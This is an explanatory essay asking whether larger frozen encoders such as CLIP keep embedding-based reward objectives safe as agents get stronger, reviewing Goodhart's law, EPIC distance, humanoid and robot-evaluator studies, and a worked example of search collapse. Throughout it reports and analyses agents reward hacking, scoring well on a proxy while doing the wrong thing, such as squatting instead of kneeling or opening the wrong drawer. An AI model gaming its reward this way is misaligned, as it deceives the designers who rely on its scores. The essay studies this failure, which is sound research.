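# Do larger pretrained encoders make embedding-based objectives safe for more capable agents?

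## How a pretrained encoder becomes an agent's objective

An embedding-based objective scores an artificial agent by comparing two vectors. A neural network called an encoder turns the agent's camera image into a vector, a long list of numbers called the image's embedding. The goal, which may be a sentence or a picture, also has an embedding, and the agent scores higher the closer the two embeddings are. Engineers usually use an encoder already trained on a large collection of images (a pretrained encoder) and keep its weights fixed, or frozen, while the agent learns or plans.

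The method appeals to researchers because many tasks are easy to describe but hard to score. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) worked with a simulated humanoid robot. The simulator has a reward for standing up, based on the height of the robot's centre of mass, but none for kneeling. Writing one by hand would mean specifying joint angles and points of contact with the floor, and having people judge thousands of attempts is expensive. Rocamonde and colleagues instead wrote the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" and used CLIP, a pretrained encoder, to measure how well each image of the robot matched it.

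### What CLIP learns from captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of encoders from OpenAI, one for images and one for text, whose outputs share a vector space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

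Training goes batch by batch. A batch holds N images and their N captions. The encoders produce a vector for each, a linear map carries the vectors into the shared space, and the program scales every vector to length one. It then computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) of every image with every caption. That gives an N × N table in which N entries belong to true pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each step involves more than a billion mismatches. For image *i* the loss is

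$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, and τ is a "temperature" that training also adjusts. The same formula applies to each caption across all images, and the final loss averages the two. Raising the similarity of the true pair lowers the loss, and so does lowering the similarity of any mismatch.

Similar meanings end up close together because people who photograph similar things tend to write similar captions, not because the formula refers to meaning. Two pictures of somebody kneeling, one in a church and one in a garden, often have captions that share words. The text encoder gives those captions similar vectors, and training pulls each picture towards its own caption and so towards the other picture.

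CLIP's training affects any objective built from it. Training pushes images apart only where their captions help to distinguish them. If captions rarely mention whether a person kneels on one knee or two, the encoder gets little training in telling the two apart. The loss also depends only on differences between similarities, so adding the same constant to every entry in the table leaves it unchanged. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore informative only when compared with the cosines for other captions or other images.

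Radford and colleagues trained eight CLIP models, with training compute varying by almost two orders of magnitude, and other groups have since trained larger ones on public data. Larger encoders in this literature have more parameters, but they have often been trained with more compute and data as well, so comparing them with smaller encoders rarely isolates the effect of size.

### Two ways to turn embeddings into a score

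With a goal in words, the basic objective is the cosine similarity between observation and text:

$$R(s) = \frac{g \cdot z(s)}{\|g\|\,\|z(s)\|}$$

Here *s* is a state of the world, *z(s)* is the embedding of the camera image in that state, and *g* is the embedding of the goal sentence. Rocamonde and colleagues also tried a variant with a second, neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot". It moves the image embedding part of the way onto the line through the neutral and goal embeddings, because they expected the direction from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot kneeling" to hold most of what matters. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the goal sentence with a list of other possible goals. The method converts the CLIP similarities into probabilities and gives a reward of 1 if the goal's probability passes a threshold and 0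 otherwise.

With a goal image, the usual objective is a squared distance, and lower is better:

$$C = \|\hat{z}_T - z_g\|^2$$

The vector $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal image, and $\hat{z}_T$ is the embedding of the current observation or of one that a model predicts *T* steps ahead. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both formulas rank states in the same order.

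In practice, objectives based on goal images differ from those based on CLIP, mostly because the encoders differ. Several systems that plan towards goal images use encoders trained on pictures or video without captions, so they cannot take a sentence as the goal. They also compare a grid of embeddings, one per image patch, whereas CLIP gives a single vector. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the frozen encoder, a large image model called I-JEPA, divides each picture into 256 patches and produces 1,280 numbers for each, so the distance to the goal sums mismatches over 327,680 numbers. If the goal picture showed a kneeling humanoid, only some of those numbers would describe its knees, and others would describe the floor, background and light.

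### Learning against the score, and searching with it

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts an agent's policy, the rule that picks an action for each observation, through trial and error to raise the total reward. Rocamonde and colleagues let the humanoid move about in the simulator and stored what the camera saw. At regular intervals, their program embedded a batch of these images with CLIP, used the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and that of "a humanoid robot kneeling" as the reward, and updated the policy with a standard algorithm. The program did not separately check where the knees were. The robot flailed at first, but some of its postures looked slightly more like kneeling and scored slightly higher, so the policy drifted towards them.

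Planning needs no trained policy, but it does need a world model, which here predicts the embedding that will follow an action rather than the image. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) froze a video encoder of about a billion parameters and trained a predictor on some 62 hours of robot-arm video and the arm's recorded movements. A humanoid with such a model would receive a picture of itself kneeling as its goal. The planner would draw many random action sequences, run each through the predictor, keep those whose final predicted embeddings were closest to the picture's embedding, draw new sequences around them, and repeat. This search procedure is called the cross-entropy method. The robot would carry out the first action of the resulting sequence, look again and replan.

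V-JEPA 2 sums the absolute differences between embeddings. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used the squared distance and a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, on tasks that included mazes and pushing objects across a table. In both cases the distance alone ranks the candidates, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes for the squared form. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) points out that the robot gets nearer to its goal only if a shorter embedding distance reflects real progress, and that it often does not when the goal is far away.

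A larger policy, a more accurate predictor or a longer search makes the agent stronger while a frozen score stays exactly as it was.

### Proxy, pressure and Goodhart's law

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can compute it. The proxy objective is the computable score the agent optimizes instead. For kneeling, the true objective can be written as a function that equals 1 when the robot kneels and 0 otherwise, and the proxy is the cosine with the sentence. No program could evaluate the true objective, so Rocamonde and colleagues had a person watch recordings and count the timesteps the robot spent kneeling.

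The proxy can differ from the designer's objective in two ways, both of which Rocamonde and colleagues list as limitations. The sentence may leave out part of what the designer meant, such as that the robot should lower itself gently, or the encoder may match the sentence badly to images. A larger encoder can reduce the second problem, but it can't recover an intention that the sentence never contained. Either problem can produce a high-scoring wrong state, one that the proxy rates at least as high as the intended goal states although it is not what the designer wanted. A deep squat might be one if the camera angle hides the shins.

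Whether an agent finds such a state depends on how hard it optimizes the proxy. This is simplest to measure in best-of-*n* sampling, in which a program draws *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A more general measure is KL divergence, which is how far the optimized policy has moved from the original one. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so 1,000 candidates give about 6 units and 60,000 give about 10. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied this measure to language models, where the proxy is a "reward model" trained to predict which answer a person would prefer. They found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a comparable amount of optimization, so KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method but not different methods. Their experiments involve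 no images or goal embeddings, so they apply to encoders only by analogy.

Over-optimization occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective falls. Reward hacking is broader and includes any case where an agent gets a high proxy score without doing what was meant. A humanoid that settles into the deep squat from the start and never kneels has hacked its reward, even though its true score was never high and so could not fall. Baumli and colleagues use "reward hacking" only for the falling curve, so their report of no reward hacking covers only over-optimization.

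The general name for these failures is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the mechanisms into four:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also chooses for the proxy's errors. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets tall players, who will on average be worse than the best ones.
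- Extremal: optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its highest readings no longer track the damage.
- Causal: acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters the marks raises the scores and teaches nobody anything.
- Adversarial: somebody else with other aims exploits the metric. In the well-known and possibly invented story, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

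All four kinds of Goodhart effect have counterparts in the kneeling robot. Among many nearly kneeling postures, the one that scores highest will do so partly because of a lucky camera angle. Longer training may produce contortions unlike anything in CLIP's photographs. The robot might change what the camera sees without changing its pose. The adversarial case is harder to place because its definition varies. Gao and colleagues use the term only for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and they thought their models were too weak to do this. Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra case only requires that a designer give an agent an incentive tied to the metric and that the agent find a way to raise the metric that the designer had not considered. Ordinary reinforcement learning against an embedding comes close to this.

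The regressional and extremal kinds differ in a way that matters for everything that follows. Suppose the proxy *M* equals the true objective *G* plus an independent error *Z*, and both *G* and *Z* follow the normal distribution. Then, as Gao and colleagues prove, the expected true value of a state with proxy score *m* is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = E[G] + (m - E[M])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

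The fraction is always positive, so regressional error of this sort can never make more optimization harmful. If the error varies as much as the goal does, each extra point of proxy still brings half a point of the goal. Gao and colleagues did see the true score fall, but they attributed most of the drop to extremal error. But the regressional result depends heavily on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of goal and error and finds that if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring states. An encoder's accuracy on ordinary images gives little information about that tail.

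### Three things people mean by "safe"

Disagreements about embedding-based objectives often come from different uses of the word "safe". Some authors mean that the agent usually does the task, which a success rate measures. Rocamonde and colleagues counted an episode as a success if the robot knelt for at least half of the timesteps, so even a perfect success rate would not show what the robot did in the rest.

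"Safe" can also mean that behaviour does not get worse as the agent gets stronger. A success rate at a single training budget cannot show this. Testing it requires a series of runs with increasing optimization pressure and a separate measure of the true objective. Rocamonde and colleagues left robustness to such pressure for future work.

Worst-case safety is a third property, a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be. A robot that kneels in 99 episodes and throws itself at the camera in the hundredth is safe on average but perhaps not in the worst case. A robot whose motors are too weak to hurt anybody is safe in the worst case, even if it never learns to kneel. Sampling episodes can disprove a worst-case claim but cannot prove it, because the claim covers every state the agent could reach.

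The question is whether enlarging the frozen encoder keeps an embedding-based objective safe, in any of these senses, as the agent optimizing it becomes more capable. Rocamonde and colleagues are optimistic. They attribute the failures they saw to the limited ability of present encoders and expect larger ones to remove most of them. Opponents start from Manheim and Garrabrant's argument that an inexact metric must diverge from its goal at extreme values, and conclude that a strong enough optimizer will defeat any fixed embedding, whatever its size. A third position is that a larger encoder can withstand more optimization but never an unlimited amount, so designers should keep optimization below their encoder's limit. This position relies on an analogy with Gao and colleagues' language-model results.

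## The case that larger encoders give safer objectives

Objectives built from CLIP tend to fail where CLIP itself is weak. Rocamonde and colleagues related every failure they met to a known limitation of the encoder. CLIP is poor at judging spatial arrangement, so it has trouble telling a robot with crossed arms from one that is just standing. It also learned from internet pictures, which look little like plain simulator graphics. They expect larger and more capable vision-language models (VLMs, models like CLIP that take in both images and text) to overcome most of these limitations, and call the method "remarkably robust as long as the VLM is large enough".

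On this view, wrong states score highly because of errors in perception. A deep squat, for example, scores well as a kneel because a weak encoder gives the two nearly the same embedding. A better encoder separates them, so the squat's score drops and the agent no longer gains anything by squatting. There is one report of this happening, in a blog post about the *VLM-RM* experiments. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) wrote that early runs with smaller CLIP models had produced behaviour that looked like reward hacking, and that it disappeared entirely with bigger models. They did not describe the behaviour or give the number of runs, so this evidence is anecdotal.

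The argument requires both that larger encoders score states more accurately and that more accurate scores leave a strong optimizer less to exploit. Nearly all the experiments test the first premise.

### Comparing a reward with the truth

Training an agent is an expensive way to test a reward, and somebody then has to watch the agent. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore also used EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions directly. Rewards can look different and still lead to the same best behaviour, for example when one is always twice the other. EPIC first subtracts from each reward the parts that cannot affect which policy is best. It then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the results over a chosen set of situations and turns it into a distance:

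$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The distance is 0 when the two rewards rise and fall together, about 0.71 when they are unrelated, and 1 when one rises exactly as the other falls.

Kneeling makes the calculation easy. Both rewards depend only on the state the robot reaches, so the subtraction removes a constant and leaves the correlation alone. The true reward *R* is 1 for kneeling and 0 otherwise, which gives

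$$\rho = \frac{\sigma(R)}{\sigma(R_{\text{CLIP}})}\left(\bar{R}_{\text{CLIP}}^{\,\text{goal}} - \bar{R}_{\text{CLIP}}^{\,\text{other}}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation and the bracket holds the gap between CLIP's average score on kneeling images and its average on the rest. Suppose half the images show kneeling, the averages are 0.30 and 0.28, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02. Then ρ is 0.5 and the distance is 0.5. If the same gap came with a standard deviation of 0.0125, ρ would be 0.8 and the distance about 0.32. EPIC distance here measures how cleanly the encoder separates kneeling from everything else in the collection, and because it averages over that collection, a low value guarantees little about the single highest-scoring state an optimizer could find.

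The choice of images therefore matters a great deal. Rocamonde and colleagues gathered images from all saved checkpoints of the training run that reached the highest CLIP reward with their largest encoder, and one author labeled each image as kneeling or not. They then scored every encoder on this collection. Any odd posture that an agent might have learned from a smaller encoder would appear in the collection only if the largest encoder's agent had passed through it too.

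Rocamonde and colleagues also used EPIC distance to test the variant with a neutral second sentence, which they call goal-baseline regularization. With *z*, *g* and *b* as the unit-length embeddings of the image, the goal sentence and the neutral sentence, and *L* as the line through *b* and *g*, the reward is

$$R_{\text{reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L z + (1-\alpha)\,z - g\right\|^2$$

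At α = 0 this is the ordinary cosine similarity. At α = 1 the formula uses only the image's position along the line and ignores everything else about the picture, such as the colour of the floor. The line between two short sentences may not capture everything kneeling involves, so Rocamonde and colleagues tuned α, and most intermediate values beat both extremes. Regularization lowered the EPIC distance for encoders of every size but helped the small ones most. This fits the optimistic view, since a good encoder should need less regularization to ignore the floor.

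### Eight humanoid tasks and four sizes of CLIP

Before the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues tried two standard toy problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a mountain. They removed the rule that ends an episode when the pole falls, because with it any positive reward would teach the agent to balance. CLIP's score for the pole peaked when the pole was upright. Its score for the car peaked in roughly the right place but was poorly shaped on the way up, and no agent learned the task. Once they gave the car and mountain realistic textures, agents succeeded every time at most settings of α.

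Textures mattered as much for the humanoid. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera angled slightly downwards raised it to 100%. These results support the diagnosis that CLIP fails on pictures unlike its training data. They also show that the quality of the objective depends on more than the encoder. With the same encoder, a robot in a drab room with a badly placed camera might succeed only 36% of the time.

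Rocamonde and colleagues then used their largest encoder on eight tasks, each with the first sentence they thought of. For each task they trained four runs of 10 million steps, picked the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward, and had a rater watch 100 episodes. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips and 0% for standing on one leg and crossing the arms.

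A humanoid with its hands on its hips or its arms crossed looks much like one that is just standing, and they conjecture that those two tasks failed because current CLIP models cannot see the difference. The third task, standing on one leg, may be impossible in the simulator because the humanoid's feet are round, and in that case no encoder would help. Regularization did not fix any of the three failures. A mild setting made no clear difference, and stronger ones made things worse.

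The five successes are stronger evidence than they may look, because choosing the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward adds some optimization beyond training. Each run saved about 78 checkpoints, one every 128,000 steps, so the chosen checkpoint had the highest reward of roughly 300 and still did the task. But 100 successes in 100 episodes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and the rater used only five grades, from no timesteps spent on the task to all of them.

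The evidence on size comes from a separate experiment that tested only kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues compared RN50, one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, with three successively larger encoders, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, from OpenCLIP, an open project that retrained CLIP on public data. They trained agents with two random seeds per encoder. The success rate was 0% for RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, and 100% for ViT-bigG-14, the largest CLIP model then available to the public. EPIC distance, by contrast, fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of encoder size.

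The smooth fall in EPIC distance is the best support for the optimists, because it suggests that accuracy improves predictably as encoders grow. The sudden jump in success is harder to interpret, because a designer who knew only the EPIC distances could not have told which encoder would work. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the exact point is difficult to predict. The three zero success rates are also ambiguous. An agent might fail to kneel because the weak encoder's score gives it too little guidance, so that it moves aimlessly for 10 million steps, or because it settles on some other posture that scores well. Only the second agent has hacked its reward. If all three failures were of the first kind, the experiment would show that larger encoders are better for training agents, but not that they are harder to exploit. A plot of CLIP reward beside true kneeling for the failed runs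 would distinguish the two cases.

The study also covers only one task, because rating more would have taken too much human time, though Lindner and colleagues expect similar results elsewhere. The rater was one of the authors, and Rocamonde and colleagues concede that their protocol is very basic and may be biased. Bias could hardly explain the difference between 0% and 100%, but it could matter for the EPIC distances, which use the same kind of labels. The encoders also differ in more than size. RN50 is a convolutional network trained on OpenAI's private data, while the other three are transformers trained on public data, so only those three can be compared reasonably cleanly. Two of those failed and one succeeded.

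### Many goals, and a score with a threshold

Baumli and colleagues tested the same idea at Google DeepMind on a wider range of goals, using their thresholded reward. The probability that has to pass the threshold compares the intended goal *l* with every goal on their list:

$$p = \frac{\exp(z \cdot g_l/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(z \cdot g_{l'}/\tau)}$$

If the goal is to open the calculator on a phone, the competing goals might be to open Gmail, Chrome or the clock. The agent gets a reward when the screen looks sufficiently more like the calculator than like the other apps. Baumli and colleagues chose the competing goals from tasks they knew were possible and kept them fixed throughout training.

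An episode ends as soon as the reward is 1, so the agent gains nothing by scoring far above the threshold and has little reason to seek out bizarre states. But any wrong state just above the threshold earns the same reward as the real goal. The probability also depends only on how the listed goals compare with one another, so a screen that looks little like any of them can still pass if it resembles the calculator slightly more than the rest.

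Baumli and colleagues ran experiments in two settings. In Playhouse, a simulated home, the agent has a first-person view and must find an object, lift it, or place it near another object. In AndroidEnv, an emulated phone, the agent opens apps by touch, from ten common ones in the easier task and fifty more in the harder one. They trained agents from scratch on the CLIP reward alone, recorded the simulator's true reward without showing it to the agents, and tested the agents on goals held out from training.

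The size comparison used encoders with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on Playhouse. On a fixed set of recordings, larger models gave better precision (the share of rewarded states that were real successes) at the same recall (the share of real successes that earned a reward). Agents trained on the larger models' rewards also earned higher true returns. The encoders came from two families, a convolutional network called NFNet and a transformer called Swin, so architecture varied along with size here too. The wording of the goal also affected results. On the phone, "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", probably because captions on the internet describe pictures and rarely give orders.

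Baumli and colleagues come closer than Rocamonde and colleagues to a test of robustness, because they plotted the proxy and the true reward over the course of training, as optimization pressure increased. The two rose together. There was a systematic gap between them, because the encoder credited some failures as successes, but the true reward never fell while the proxy kept rising "within the training budget". That limit matters because the agents were learning from scratch, and for most of such a run there are easy gains that improve both scores. Any over-optimization would come after those gains run out. Neither study trained agents for longer and longer against encoders of several sizes, so neither can show whether a larger encoder postpones a fall in the true reward, prevents it or makes no difference.

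### What the proponents leave open

The optimists have made many of these points themselves. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that as tasks become more complex, a single sentence is more likely to leave out part of what the person wants. They suggest specifying complicated tasks in several steps, perhaps through dialogue between the user and the model. They also consider it crucial in practice to monitor trained agents independently of the automated reward. A monitor with the same blind spots as the encoder would miss an agent that exploits them, so a second CLIP model would be a poor choice.

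Lindner and colleagues say more explicitly that they do not propose aligning powerful systems with the basic scheme alone. They regard it as a toy model of schemes in which a pretrained model oversees another model. They name robustness to optimization pressure as the first major open question, and want to know how the size of the supervising model and the power of the agent affect when reward hacking occurs.

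The 2023 papers claim that accuracy improves with encoder size, that the observed failures look like perception failures, and that there was little hacking in the tasks tested. This is narrower than claiming that scale solves the problem. The first claim is the easiest to check against later work.

### Whether size still helps

The closest recent test of embedding rewards comes from outside robotics. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write programs that draw pictures, with the similarity between the drawing and the request as the reward. Larger encoders did not reliably help. CLIP ViT-L/14 barely beat the smaller ViT-B/32, and the large SigLIP scored a few points below the base version. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a later encoder of the same general kind, consistently produced drawings that matched their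 requests better, which the paper attributes to SigLIP's richer and more diverse training data. All these text-and-image encoders are much smaller than ViT-bigG-14, so the result does not contradict the jump on kneeling, but it suggests that a modest increase in size can matter less than the training data.

CLIP consists of two encoders that can grow separately, so its size is not a single quantity. Char (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained CLIP models with many combinations of image and text encoders and measured how well they classified images without further training. For most image encoders, performance peaked at a certain text encoder size and fell beyond it, even though the whole model had more parameters. An oversized text encoder spread the embeddings more evenly but worsened the match between images and their captions, and an objective with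 a goal in words depends on that match. Char traced the fall to overfitting and fixed it by setting a different weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for each encoder. Larger models can therefore still be better if their builders adjust the training, but a higher parameter count alone does not guarantee it.

Small encoders also remain in use because they need less compute. *Reward-Zero* (2026) bases its reward on CLIP ViT-B/32, which is smaller than the ViT-L-14 that failed to teach kneeling. The encoder takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, 400 times faster than having a vision-language model write captions, and it was better at recognizing forward progress on a test of only 18 transitions. An agent that needs a score at each of millions of steps may get whichever encoder its compute budget allows.

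Most robotics researchers now use a different kind of score. They show a vision-language model a video of the robot, describe the task, and ask how well the robot did. This method doesn't use embedding distance, so evidence about it applies to embedding-based objectives only by analogy, but it tests the same belief that a larger model makes a better judge. Outside robotics, *PromptEcho* (2026) supports that belief. It trains an image generator using a vision-language model as the judge, and compares judges with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Training with the larger judge gave a net win-rate advantage of 26.8 percentage points, compared with 18.3 for the smaller one, and better results on three of four public benchmarks.

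Three robotics benchmarks now compare models of different sizes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 models grade 2,831 episodes of real robots from 1 to 5 and measured the average distance from human-verified grades. They also trained two models, RoboReward 4B and 8B, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded instructions without changing their meaning and counted how often a model called the same video a failure under one wording and a success under another. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots and scored, among other things, how well each detects forward steps and setbacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives results for models from the same series, smallest first.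 The figures for contradictory verdicts are for rewordings that turn an action into a description of the goal, or the reverse.

| Benchmark | Models | Measure | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 4B, 8B | average error (lower is better) | 1.032, 0.892 |
| | GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 | | 0.691, 0.811 |
| | RoboReward 4B, 8B | | 0.845, 0.665 |
| Jeung and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 8B, 32B, 235B | contradictory verdicts (lower is better) | 0.257, 0.193, 0.257 |
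| | Gemma 3 12B, 27B | | 0.207, 0.321 |
| | RoboReward 4B, 8B | | 0.086, 0.114 |
| Liang, Lin and colleagues | VLAC 2B, 8B | detecting steps and setbacks (higher is better) | 0.352, 0.374 |
| | Robo-Dopamine 3B, 8B | | 0.384, 0.411 |
| | RynnValue 4B, 8B | | 0.509, 0.511 |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 | | 0.509, 0.553, 0.603 |

Doubling a small model usually reduces its average error, as Rocamonde and colleagues would expect. Commercial models also improve from the cheapest version to the most expensive, at least on this benchmark, but the companies do not publish the models' sizes, and the versions may also differ in training. However, GPT-5 mini graded more accurately than GPT-5. The larger versions of three specialized robot evaluators, VLAC, Robo-Dopamine and RynnValue, each gained less than 0.03 over the smaller ones, and Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that "scale alone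 does not close the gaps". Size made more difference to how well Robo-Dopamine's final scores ranked whole attempts by completion, with rank agreement rising from 0.113 for the small model to 0.263 for the large one. In the newer generation of Robo-Dopamine, the larger model was slightly worse.

Contradictory verdicts matter more for safety than average error. RoboReward 8B is more accurate than the 4B version but gives contradictory verdicts slightly more often under two of the three kinds of rewording. Jeung and colleagues also used the models to choose the best of several recorded attempts, a mild form of optimization. Among models with similar average error, those that gave more contradictory verdicts chose worse attempts. Average error was therefore not enough to predict how well a model would do once its scores were optimized, even mildly.

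The way evaluators fail also matters. Liang, Lin and colleagues included attempts in which the robot puts an object in the wrong place. General-purpose models detected drops well but barely detected wrong placements, presumably because a wrong placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. The researchers then counted how often these failures, or attempts that went through the motions without the required effect, were high-scoring wrong states, meaning they scored as high as the typical completed attempt. This was true of half or more of the failures under VLAC-Cut, which nominally has 30 billion parameters, but of few under the smaller Robometer, which has 4 billion.

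Training data explains more of these differences than size does. Robot recordings consist mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by pairing successful videos with instructions the robot had not carried out and by cutting videos short. When they left these examples out of the 4B model's training, its average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, over three times the change they got from doubling the size. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the evaluator in *Robometer* on more than a million recordings, including failures. It beat the existing evaluators by 14% on average at ranking attempts, although at least one of them had twice as many parameters. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that three leading evaluators overrate unsafe behaviour and shortcuts that only appear to complete the task. They attribute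 this to the scarcity of recorded failures, and found that modest exposure to real bad behaviour made the scores agree better with people's preferences.

The prompt can also affect how well a model grades. *D&A* (2026) reports that with a simple prompt, leading models detect only success and miss partial progress. When asked first to describe what happens in the video and then to grade it against explicit criteria, they matched or beat specially trained models. The models already had this capability, but the simple prompt did not elicit it.

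Optimists may still be right that better evaluators make better objectives. But this evidence weakens the claim that a designer can use a frozen, off-the-shelf encoder and rely on larger versions to improve the objective. Much of the improvement in robot evaluators has come from collecting failures and training on them, and CLIP was originally appealing because it didn't require that work.

Lee and colleagues also provide the best evidence that more accurate reward models produce better agents. In three simulated tasks, they trained policies against copies of a reward model saved at different stages of its training, and each copy's accuracy on held-out episodes correlated with the resulting policy's performance at 0.83. On a real robot arm, training with RoboReward 8B raised success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel from 5% to 50%, and at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. Training with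 a less accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, reached 10% and 45%, and training with a human giving the rewards reached 75% and 90%. But these success rates come from one fixed training budget, and they don't show what the robot did when it failed.

*CriticHack* (2026) trains robot policies against frozen visual rewards, including Robometer's, and checks the outcomes in the simulator's own records, which are not given to the reward models. In one task, the robot should open the middle drawer, but an upper drawer is already partly open and the robot may open that one by mistake. Liang, Lin and colleagues report that training against such a reward can raise both task success and wrong-object failures. A designer who tracked only the success rate would conclude that the objective was working and miss that the robot was also opening the wrong drawer more often.

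## The case that no fixed embedding survives a strong enough optimizer

EPIC distance and average grading error each summarize many states in a single number, so a proxy can do well on both and still lead a strong optimizer to the wrong state.

### One wrong state in ten thousand

Suppose a robot can reach 10,000 states and 100 of them are goals. The true objective is 1 in the goal states and 0 in the rest. The proxy equals the true objective everywhere except in one non-goal state, where its value is 1.1.

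As with kneeling, both rewards depend only on the state the robot reaches, so EPIC distance depends only on their correlation. The correlation over the 10,000 states is about 0.994, which gives a distance of about 0.055, while unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart. Real learned rewards are harder to measure because, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out, EPIC's subtraction step evaluates them on transitions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

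Despite the small distance, a planner that scores all 10,000 states picks the wrong one every time. A weaker planner that draws states at random, possibly meeting the same one twice, and keeps the best has these chances:

| States drawn | Keeps a goal state | Keeps the wrong state | Finds neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.8% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| 460 | 94.6% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% | under 0.1% |
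| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | under 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% | under 0.1% |

Success peaks at about 460 draws and then collapses, although the proxy is the same in every row. A team that tested the robot with 460 draws would see it succeed 95% of the time and might reasonably expect a longer search to do better.

EPIC distance is barely sensitive to the error that causes the collapse. If a better encoder lowered the wrong state's score from 1.1 to 1.01, the distance would fall to 0.051 and a full search would still fail every time, whereas at 0.99 the distance would be 0.050 and a full search would always succeed. The distance also shrinks as the world grows. With a million states, 10,000 goals and still only one wrong state at 1.1, it is about 0.0055, and a full search still fails every time.

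*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proves that EPIC distance bounds the true reward an agent loses by following the wrong reward function, and that the bound goes to zero as the distance does. But in the 10,000-state example the loss is total at a distance of 0.055, so any valid bound has to allow a total loss there. More generally, *STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC distance gives no bound on how much reward the agent might lose relative to all the reward available, which is what a designer wants to know.

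### When a proxy is unhackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, one earns more proxy reward and the other earns more true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any one detail it includes. "A humanoid robot kneeling" does badly on this test because it leaves out the furniture, the bystanders and the robot's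 own joints.

The cleaning robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but most learning algorithms use policies that choose actions with some probability. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stricter result for these policies. If all of them are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

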